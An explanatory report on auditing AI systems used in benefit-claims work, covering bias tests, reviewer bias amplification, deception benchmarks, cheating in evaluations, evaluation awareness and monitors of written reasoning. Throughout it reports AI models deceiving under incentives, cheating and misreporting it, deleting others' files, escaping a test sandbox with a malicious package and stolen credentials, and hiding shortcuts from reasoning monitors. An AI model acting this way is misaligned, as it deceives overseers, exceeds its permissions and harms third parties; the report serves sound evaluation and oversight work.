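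All of this depends on knowing each group's base rate of invalid claims. If investigators look harder at group B's claims, they will find more invalid ones there, even if the true rates are the same. The agency would then be using the results of its past suspicion to justify the gap. Checking a random sample of claims, all in the same way, reduces this problem. The sample may need extra claims from group B, since a smaller group supplies fewer test cases.

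### Paired tests

In a paired test, the system judges two copies of a case that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name. If the results differ consistently, the signal must be the cause. Economists first used the method on human employers, sending them fictitious job applications. In one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

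*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated this design with 14 language models and 6,006 real job postings. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of candidates and decided whether each candidate should get a phone interview. The candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

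The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models with complete results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then brought them back towards it. The evidence for this trend is weak because the test included only one model from 2023. But an employer shouldn't assume that a new model has the same bias as an old one, or that a bias will favour the same group that human employers do.

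The net gap also hides many cases in which the two candidates were treated differently. Llama-3.1-8B gave them different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a net gap of 3 points. An auditor should report both figures, since an applicant who lost an interview because of their name is still harmed when the differences cancel out overall.

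Other studies of hiring disagree about the direction of bias. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to the task produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps. In another 2025 study, by An and colleagues, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. Checking race and gender separately could miss a penalty that falls on one combination of the two.

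Keita and colleagues found that models estimated higher salaries for men. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They then had five mostly older models estimate a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. With GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the male average was $899 higher.

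Names and pronouns explain only part of that gap. The male versions also contained words like "decisive" and the female ones words like "empathetic", reflecting how people often describe men and women. For 300 of the résumés, the researchers gave both versions the same descriptions. A male name, title and pronouns then raised the estimate in only four of eight combinations of model and role. Where that effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Stereotyped wording raised the male estimate in all eight combinations. Removing names from applications would therefore leave much of this gap in place.

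The most recent test covers hiring, lending and medicine. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used twelve applicant or patient profiles in each field and changed only the name. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked it against others. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White names, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often.

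This is good evidence against a large effect of names on these models' hiring decisions, but it is weaker elsewhere. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as one from an earlier study of charitable aid. They could for hiring, but their tests of lending and medical triage were not sensitive enough. They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to check their method, which reliably found the larger ones but not the smallest, which were about the size of the effects in dispute. Few audits include a check like this, and without one it is hard to know how much to trust a finding of "no bias".

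The order in which candidates were listed mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest effect of race on the same measure, though the difference could be due to chance. Employers who use a model to rank applicants should run it more than once, shuffling the list each time.

Names are also a limited signal of a person's group. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English. Deleting the name from a résumé may not hide the person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence from nine models that the résumé's prose still reveals it.

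A paired test can also miss bias that doesn't depend on the signal it changes. Suppose the claims assistant misreads forms from clinics that mostly serve group B. Changing the name on a file doesn't change the form, so both copies get the same wrong answer and the test shows no bias. Comparing false refusals between groups on real files would reveal the problem but not its cause. The agency needs both tests, plus a paired test that swaps the form and keeps the medical facts the same.

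### How bias spreads to reviewers

The usual safeguard against a biased recommendation is a person who can overrule it. That protection is weaker if working with the system changes the person's own judgement.

Glickman and Sharot studied bias amplification in experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 participants saw sets of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labeled the sets "sad" 65% of the time.

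Another 50 people then did the task, first alone and then with the classifier. Alone, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. With the classifier, they gave an initial answer for each set, saw the classifier's answer, and could then change their own. Their initial answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block of trials, so they had absorbed the bias and were applying it to new sets.

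Participants who instead saw other people's answers showed no significant shift. This is partly because the classifier was more biased than the people were, but it also mattered whether participants thought the answers came from an AI system. When the researchers passed the classifier off as a human participant, the bias in the last block reached only 55.3%. Participants also changed their answers in 33% of disagreements with a system they knew was AI, compared with 11% of disagreements with people.

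In a further experiment, the image generator Stable Diffusion produced White men in 85% of its pictures of a financial manager, although men of all races hold only 44.3% of those jobs in the United States. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

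In a task about moving dots, working with an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally. Asking reviewers whether a system has affected their judgement is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

The online participants made quick judgements, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effects last. A caseworker with ten minutes and a full file may resist the system's influence better, or may resist it less well after seeing its recommendations every day for years. The experiments do cast doubt on the popular remedy of having reviewers record their own view before they see the recommendation, because participants in the faces experiment did this and their judgements still drifted.

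To measure the drift, an agency can have caseworkers decide a random sample of files before it introduces the assistant, and record the gap between groups. It can then repeat this every few months with new files, again without the assistant's recommendations. If the gap grows while the mix of claims stays the same, the caseworkers are probably absorbing the assistant's bias.

The agency also has to measure amplification against a fixed reference. Suppose the gap in final decisions was 12 points before the assistant was introduced and rises to 14, 16 and 18 over the next three years. Amplification is only 2 points each year when measured against the previous year, which is easy to dismiss, but it reaches 6 points when measured against the last year before the assistant. If the agency then trains a new model on the third year's decisions, a developer who uses the training data as the reference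 would count all 18 points as the starting gap.

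## Measuring deceptive behaviour

Error rates and comparisons between groups both count wrong answers, but neither shows whether the system had the right answer and reported something else. When the claims assistant writes "No medical certificate on file" about a file that contains one, a tester still has to find out whether it misread the scan or had information that contradicted its report.

### Whether deception requires intention

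Researchers disagree about whether output must serve a goal to count as deceptive. Shi and colleagues define deception by its effect, calling output deceptive if it systematically creates or sustains false beliefs in people, and they include even hallucination. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) require a goal. In *DECEPEVAL*, they study agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and say an agent deceives when it misrepresents the situation in pursuit of its objectives.

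Testers can apply the first definition without settling whether a language model has beliefs or intentions, and users are misled whether or not it has them. However, this definition counts both honest mistakes and cover-ups as deception. Requiring a goal distinguishes the two, which helps with prediction. A system that misreports to meet a target will probably do so more often when the target gets harder, but there is no particular reason to expect the same of a system that misreports because it misreads scans.

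A goal is difficult to prove, though. Shi and colleagues would want evidence that the system pursues some objective, that it represents misleading someone as a way to advance that objective, and that it chose its output for that reason. Even DecepEval, Xu and colleagues' benchmark, doesn't check all of this. It marks a run as deceptive if the agent's words or actions misrepresent the facts available to it, and the reader has to infer the goal from the circumstances.

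An agency usually does not need proof that an AI assistant intended to deceive, because an assistant that misreports what it found is unreliable either way. Caseworkers need to know how often it misreports and under what conditions, and a test can measure both.

### What existing tests cover

Shi and colleagues rank misleading output by how strongly a goal drives it, and also classify it by what it misrepresents and how it misleads. A model can misrepresent the outside world or its own confidence, reasoning, sources or abilities. If it pursues goals, it can also misrepresent those goals and what it plans to do next.

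An AI system can mislead by fabrication, omission or what Shi and colleagues call "pragmatic distortion", which means framing a true statement so that people draw a false conclusion. A claims assistant fabricates if it writes that a file has no certificate when it has found one. It omits if it lists everything that counts against the claim but leaves out the certificate. It distorts if it writes "The file contains no certificate issued this month" when last month's certificate is still valid.

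Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks. All of them test fabrication, but only nine test omission. Three touch on misleading framing, and none makes it the main subject. Omission and misleading framing are probably tested less because they take more work to mark. A tester only needs to know the truth to mark a fabrication. Marking an omission requires deciding beforehand what the answer should have included, and marking misleading framing requires working out what a reader would conclude from it.

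This gap matters for a task like processing benefit claims, where much of the output is summaries. A model could pass every fabrication test and still write summaries that steer caseworkers towards refusing claims. Shi and colleagues suspect that a system with a reason to deceive may favour misleading framing because it is the hardest method to detect.

An agency could fill some of the gap itself. To check for omissions, experienced caseworkers could read a sample of files and list the facts a fair summary must mention, and a tester could count how many are missing from each summary. To check the framing, one caseworker could judge each claim from the summary alone and another from the full file. If the first refuses noticeably more often, the summaries are misleading, even if every sentence in them is true.

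The survey also found that 76% of the benchmarks test whether models deceive users. Only 16% test whether they deceive evaluators, and 6% whether they deceive developers or the training process. A model that is honest with users might still mislead evaluators, and the agency relies on the evaluators' results.

### Asking the same question twice

One way to distinguish deception from ignorance is to establish what a model believes before giving it a reason to say something else. The best-known test of this kind is MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues published in 2025. The tester asks a question neutrally, then asks it again in a situation that pushes the model towards a false answer. MASK measures accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts, and honesty by comparing the answer under pressure with the neutral one.

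Suppose a claimant's certificate is valid, and the tester asks the claims assistant about it twice:

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Valid | Yes | Yes |
| Valid | Not valid | Yes | No |
| Not valid | Not valid | No | Yes |
| Not valid | Valid | No | No |

A test that scored only the answers given under pressure would count both the second and third rows as failures, although the third is an honest mistake. It would also pass the last row, where the assistant says something true that contradicts what it otherwise believes.

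The method works only if the neutral answer reasonably reflects what the model believes. If that answer changes each time the tester asks, the model has no stable belief to contradict, and a different answer under pressure is weak evidence of deception. A model that gives the same false answer with and without pressure will pass as honest, even if it has the right information. The method also compares two explicit statements, so it cannot detect deception by omission.

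### Comparing neutral and induced conditions

DecepEval compares a model's behaviour with and without an inducement, something that makes deception useful or easy. It contains 1,532 pairs of tasks set in 28 professional fields, including clinical medicine, aviation safety and financial compliance. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, files and tools, but the one without the inducement has only routine instructions.

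The inducement to deceive might be pressure, as when an editor warns an agent that it could be replaced if it misses a deadline, or an incentive, such as a better ranking. It might be an opportunity, such as a system that checks only whether the attachments are complete and accepts whatever else the agent reports. Or it might be a conflict, as when a department asks an agent to assess a claim but also wants it to keep the original conclusion.

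The agent always receives the relevant facts. In one task, a tool returns an error message because the requested file doesn't exist, and the test checks whether the agent reports downloading it anyway. A false report is therefore less likely to be an honest mistake than a misread scan is, although an agent can still lose track of a message it received many steps earlier.

Xu and colleagues tested nine models. On average, the inducements raised the deception rate from 10% to 51% in tasks that involve using tools and from 10% to 37% in coding tasks. In long tasks, where new facts arrive along the way and the agent has to correct its earlier work, the rate rose from 31% to 87%. These are the results of five of the models on the long tasks:

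| Model | Neutral | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.1% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.3% | 83.3% |

Grok 4.5 looks far more honest than Claude Opus 5 in the neutral versions but less honest in the induced ones. Rankings also changed with the type of task. Under inducement, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived in 81% of tool tasks and 22% of coding tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 36% of tool tasks and 68% of coding tasks. An agency could easily choose the wrong model if it relied on neutral results, or on results from a different type of work than it needs the model to do.

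Induced rates were highest in medicine and life sciences (74%), law and public governance (73%) and finance and management (73%), and lowest in software engineering (37%). Xu and colleagues suggest this is because software is easier to check, since running the tests exposes an agent's false claim that its code works. Checking a claim in medicine or law may require someone to reconstruct the evidence behind several decisions.

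But the software figure is almost identical to the average for coding tasks, so the differences between professions may largely reflect differences between types of task. The category that covers AI and computer science, which is about as technical as software, had an induced rate of 72%. These results are therefore a reason for a hospital to test for deception in its own work, not an estimate of how much worse models behave in medicine.

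The amount of deception also depended on the kind of inducement. In the tool tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. This is a problem for MASK, which varies only pressure, according to Xu and colleagues.

Adding more inducements doesn't necessarily make a test harsher. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of tool tasks when given only an incentive. When Xu and colleagues added pressure, conflict and opportunity, its deception rate fell to 19.3%, and the share of tasks it openly refused rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many of its responses contained safety warnings, so the combination probably made the manipulation obvious. The experiment covered only one model and one order of adding inducements. Still, it suggests that testers should include a single ordinary-looking incentive, such as a daily target, because an agency is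 most likely to create that kind by accident.

Another language model, Claude Fable 5, labelled which runs were deceptive. On a sample of 100, its labels matched those of human volunteers 97% of the time. A 3% disagreement matters little when a rate rises from 3.1% to 99.6%, but it is too large for a reliable comparison of 1.5% with 3.1%, so the order of the top two models in the neutral column means very little.

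The agency could build a similar test from 1,000 old files that each contain a valid certificate. It would run every file through the claims assistant twice, once with no target and once with a target for files closed per day, and keep a log of what the assistant found. The results might look like this:

| False reports that no certificate exists | No target | Daily target |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant had missed the certificate | 20 | 45 |
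| The assistant had found the certificate | 2 | 70 |
| Total | 22 | 115 |

In this invented example, the target adds 93 false reports. Of these, 25 are extra oversights, perhaps because the assistant searched less thoroughly, and only the other 68 are evidence of deception. Without the log, the agency would probably have attributed all 93 to deception.

Paired tests cover only the inducements that testers think of. The difference in deception rates between the two versions also leaves out deception that occurs equally in both, so testers have to report the rate in the neutral version as well as the increase.

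### Checking reports against the record

When an agent runs commands and changes files, a tester can compare its account of its work with a record of what it did. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests that allow this comparison. The models had to hack into a simulated computer system, within set limits, to find a hidden string of characters. A model cheated if it went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule, for example by searching the internet for the solution or probing the testing software for the answer.

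*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in AISI's analysis tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, across 475 runs per model. AISI treats these rates as minimums because the language model that searched the runs for cheating may have missed some cases.

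A configuration mistake made one task impossible to solve. The model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. An ordinary test with solvable tasks would not have shown what this model would do when stuck.

Cheating isn't necessarily deception. A model that looks up the answer and says so has broken a rule but misled nobody, and AISI uses "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive. What the models said afterwards therefore matters. When AISI asked, they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Constantin's summary, that most models would not admit cheating, goes further than AISI's finding. Models that did acknowledge an action often described it as allowed, and AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules.

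A small, informal experiment in Minh Hoang's *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (2026) suggests that misunderstandings can explain a lot of apparent cheating. Hoang told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure "your ability" at chess, and left a chess program within its reach. The model used the program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. When the instructions defined its ability as its own knowledge and reasoning, it didn't use the program in any of five games. Testers should therefore check that the rules clearly forbid a behaviour before calling it cheating. But the model never mentioned the program in its final output in the first 20 games, so anyone who read only that output would have been misled about how it had played.

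The widest recent comparison of cheating comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the lowest rate as 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

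Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. Claude Opus 5.5 had a measured rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to the 1.1% that Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Sol or the 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be due to chance, but many of the smaller gaps may not be real.

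An average over scenarios can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 4%. If that scenario resembled the agency's own work, this figure would be badly misleading. Buyers should look at the results for each type of task before the average.

Checking the record is also laborious. Meta's HackBench benchmark tests how well models can find cheating in the logs of AI agents doing research. 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* that the logs contain 264 commands on average, typically only one of which is a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.9 out of 100 on F1, which here combines the share of flagged commands that were cheating with the share of cheating commands that the model found. Only one other model scored above 53. The researchers inserted the cheating in 128 of the 169 logs, so the scores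 might differ for cheating that agents devise on their own.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one, which avoids much of the work of reviewing the agent's behaviour. This should give a more dependable count than human inspection or a model's verdict, but the count excludes any other shortcuts the agent may find.

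The agent also must be unable to change the record, which rules out a processing log that the claims assistant writes itself. Even a perfect log won't expose a summary that misleads with true statements, because the log and the summary will agree.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers can check it for plans to deceive. This reasoning can be strong evidence. For example, AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it, which makes it hard to argue that the model had misunderstood the rules.

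Innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action itself, because it decides for each action how much to write. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. An agency that buys a model through an ordinary subscription is unlikely to get better access than a government institute.

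Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Shi and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which developers built a monitor of the models' reasoning into training. The models learned to disguise their reasoning and continued to cheat. An agency that plans to rely on written reasoning should therefore ask the developer whether the model was ever penalised for the content of its reasoning.

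Researchers are also trying to compare a model's output with its internal activity, which sometimes contains signs of the correct answer even when the output is false. In principle this could catch deception that leaves no trace in the text, but Shi and colleagues say the methods are still imperfect.

### Comparing test results with ordinary use

A model's rate of deception or cheating can be high in tests and tiny in ordinary work, and both figures can be correct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model attempted to cheat about 20% of the time during training. It also reports that the model misrepresented what a user had authorised, or otherwise worked around restrictions to finish a task, less than 0.01% of the time.

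These figures describe different behaviour, so they would differ even if the settings were identical. But the settings matter as well, because deception depends so much on inducements. If s is the share of uses that involve an inducement, then

rate in use = s × induced rate + (1 − s) × neutral rate.

In DecepEval's tool tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in 4.5% of the neutral versions and 45.5% of the induced ones. If 2% of an organisation's tasks involved a similar inducement, the expected rate of deception would be 5.3%. If every task involved one, such as a daily target that applied to every file, the expected rate would be 45.5%. A test can estimate the neutral and induced rates, but only the organisation can find out what share of its tasks involve an inducement. These estimates also assume that the real inducements are as strong as the ones in the test, and that the model behaves the same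 way whether or not it recognises that it is probably being tested.

Testers also know the truth in advance, while in ordinary use people can count only the deception they notice. If a system misreports 2% of files and reviewers catch one case in ten, the recorded rate will be 0.2%, and that rate would rise if reviewers caught more cases, even if the system behaved the same.

Rates can also have different denominators. If an agent runs 264 commands to complete a task and cheats with one of them, it has cheated in 100% of its runs but only 0.4% of its commands. A developer could accurately report the second figure, but a buyer who compared it with Gray Swan's rates, which are shares of runs, would greatly underestimate how often the agent cheats.

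User complaints can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many uses went well. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which a language model sorted into categories. Nobody has verified the reports, but they are still helpful for deciding what to test. The most common category is overeagerness, with 1,566 reports, compared with 217 for gaming a measure of success. Of all the reports, 121 describe severe harm.

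An agency can get a better estimate by adding test files to the assistant's ordinary workload. Suppose one file in 200 is an invented claim with a valid certificate. The assistant handles it under the same targets and instructions as the real claims, the agency knows the right answer, and no claimant loses money if the assistant gets it wrong. With 100,000 real claims a year, the agency would have about 500 test files. That is enough to notice if the assistant misreports several per cent of certificates, but not enough to measure a rate as low as one in ten thousand.

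## Why behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in use

Suppose the claims assistant overlooks a valid medical certificate in 2% of test files, and the agency concludes that it will overlook about 2% of certificates next year. The agency is assuming that the test measures what it cares about, that the test cases resemble real ones, that the model did not learn the answers in advance, and that the model behaves as it would if nobody were testing it. A failure of the last assumption is the hardest to deal with, because it can distort the results of every other test.

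### Whether the test measures the right thing

A model could do very well on a test of benefits law and still be a poor benefits assistant. The test would show whether it knows the rules, but much of the job is finding a certificate in a badly scanned file.

Published benchmarks often have this problem. In *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks targeted qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, whose definitions were vague or contested. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Some of these benchmarks may still measure something useful, but a buyer should read a benchmark's questions before trusting that it measures what its name suggests.

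*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a related problem, in which a measure gives the same reading whether or not the system is failing, and nothing else raises an alarm. It cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of evaluation while the variety of its outputs fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level. The claims assistant might similarly drift towards giving the same reason in every refusal letter while its share of correct recommendations stayed level.

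Often a known check would expose the failure. A New York lawyer filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented, and looking them up would have shown that they didn't exist. Other failures don't show up in the organisation's existing records, so it has to collect new evidence, for example by having experts re-examine a sample of files. Bajaj classified 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning they were found only through audits, complaints or manual review. Incidents that reach courts and regulators aren't a representative sample, though, so the true share could be quite different.

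### Whether the cases resemble real ones

Small changes in wording can have large effects. In the chess experiment described earlier, a clearer definition of "ability" stopped GPT-6 Astra from using the chess program. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues replaced the right answer to 68 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points and Llama 3.3's by about 38.

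The size of the drop is a poor guide to current systems, because these models are old and the new answer may make a question harder for anyone. But an agency can run the same kind of check cheaply. For example, it could put 500 files through the assistant twice, using two sets of instructions that mean the same thing. If 30 recommendations (6%) change and the failure rate was 2% with one set of instructions, it could be as high as 8% with the other.

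Unusual circumstances are harder to anticipate than unusual wording. Anthropic's assessment of four cybersecurity incidents describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a target machine and find a secret. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

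Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and also mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated. An agency should therefore test combinations of ordinary problems. The claims assistant might cope with either a daily target or a hospital portal that is out of service, but misreport when it faces both.

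### Whether the model has seen the answers

A language model's training text can include benchmark questions and their answers. A model that has memorised an answer can get the question right without having the skill the question is supposed to test.

One way to check for this is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports such a comparison for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. The most capable models of the time showed little sign of the problem. The figures are out of date, but the method still works if the new questions stay private.

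A general-purpose model is unlikely to have seen an agency's case files, because they are private. But a claims assistant's test score can be misleadingly high if the developer trained it on the agency's old files and the agency then tests it on some of the same ones. Using files that arrived after training ended reduces this risk. Testers also have to avoid reusing one set of files too often. If a developer adjusts the assistant's instructions twenty times to improve its score on the same 1,000 files, the final instructions will suit those files better than they suit next year's files, even though the model never trained on them.

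### Detecting evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which it sometimes writes down. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a simulated pharmacy where no pharmacist was on duty and a machine was about to dispense warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the situation "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the "correct" behaviour would be, and decided to alert someone rather than stop the prescription. That may have been sensible, but the test can't show whether the model would have done the same in a real pharmacy.

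Counting a model's remarks about being tested underestimates how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore used three other methods on Mythos 5.

To check whether a model is representing the idea of being tested, researchers can use a probe, which looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. They build it by recording that activity while the model processes a prompt about being tested and a matching prompt about an ordinary conversation. The difference between the two recordings is their marker for the idea of being tested. They then sample 300 small pieces of text from each transcript of the model's work and measure how strongly the marker appears. Anthropic combined three such probes, covering testing, monitoring, and behaving differently when observed.

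Another method uses a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into a written description. Researchers count how many of the 300 descriptions refer to being evaluated. The last method is to ask the model afterwards how likely it is that the whole exchange was artificial. The question can make the model suspicious, so its answer may overstate what it noticed during the task.

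All three methods showed high rates of awareness in Mythos 5, and all gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios, which suggests they detect something real. But they agreed only weakly with one another, so each may capture a different aspect of awareness, or some may just be noisy.

Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 6% of transcripts, substantially more than earlier models. Most of these mentions came in the most extreme scenarios. Anthropic also checked how often its measures ranked a test transcript as more test-like than a real one, where 50% is chance. The two measures used on Sonnet 5, probes and the model's own ratings, both distinguished real work from fully invented scenarios with simulated tools. The ratings also distinguished real work from scenarios built from real coding sessions, but the probes did not. The ratings did not distinguish real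 work from invented scenarios that ran on a real computer system.

An agency that used only one of these measures might therefore conclude that its test was indistinguishable from real work, even though another measure could still show a difference. The real transcripts in the comparison also came from inside Anthropic, and signs of this may have made the model more suspicious than it would be of an ordinary customer's work.

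### Testing whether awareness changes behaviour

A model may notice that it is being tested and still behave exactly as usual. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5's awareness of being tested had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects", although it considers the trend worth watching.

Better evidence comes from experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested while keeping the task the same. Anthropic did this with a related trait in Mythos 5, its awareness of being graded while writing code. The researchers found the internal pattern for that awareness and suppressed it as the model worked, weakly enough not to damage its output. As a control, they suppressed an irrelevant pattern taken from two sentences about trains.

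When Mythos 5 was not aware of being graded, it was less likely to label minor decisions as judgement calls, point out its own good conduct, or say that it was following instructions. Its training reward also fell. Its solutions changed little, and the researchers saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. So the model had learned to present its work in ways that graders scored highly, and it did so partly because it was aware of being graded.

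This is reassuring about the code but less so about judgements based on how the work reads. If the claims assistant writes more careful-sounding reasons when it detects signs of grading, caseworkers in a trial could trust it more than its recommendations deserve. The experiment also covered only some of the coding tasks used in training. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the same habits became rarer although measured awareness fell only modestly, so other cues must matter too.

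Anthropic also interfered directly with Mythos 5's recognition of evaluations and describes the resulting changes in behaviour as "generally limited". But Anthropic's measures of this awareness disagree considerably, so the interference may have suppressed only part of it. Other evidence points to larger effects. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fan and colleagues in which leading models changed their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation, and larger models did this much more than smaller ones.

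A model that recognises a test can behave worse than it would in use, although people usually worry that it will behave better. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. If a model thinks nobody real can get hurt, a simulated test may overstate the harm it would do in use. The rates may also be inflated because the software running the exercise tried to provoke misbehaviour.

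However, the model's stated belief may be an excuse. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original incident after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence in isolation, were much more likely to read it as a sign of a real system. Anthropic at first accepted the model's explanation and now says it should not have.

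### What a penalty does to written reasoning

Written reasoning is weaker evidence if training penalised its content, as in the 2025 research described earlier. A more recent case includes measurements of this effect.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61% during training. Over the same period, features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

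A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning became. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, following the 26% rise, 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model was taking about a quarter more shortcuts, but a tester who read only its reasoning would see the number fall by about a tenth, and one who counted suspicious terms would see a much bigger improvement.

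This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

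A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept stating in its reasoning that the environment was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the system flagged about 50%. In a different incident, removing the reasoning caused the monitor to miss an attack. It had caught the attack only because the model had noticed the harm it was doing and described it. A tester should therefore run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate when the results differ.

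### How deception can spoil other evidence

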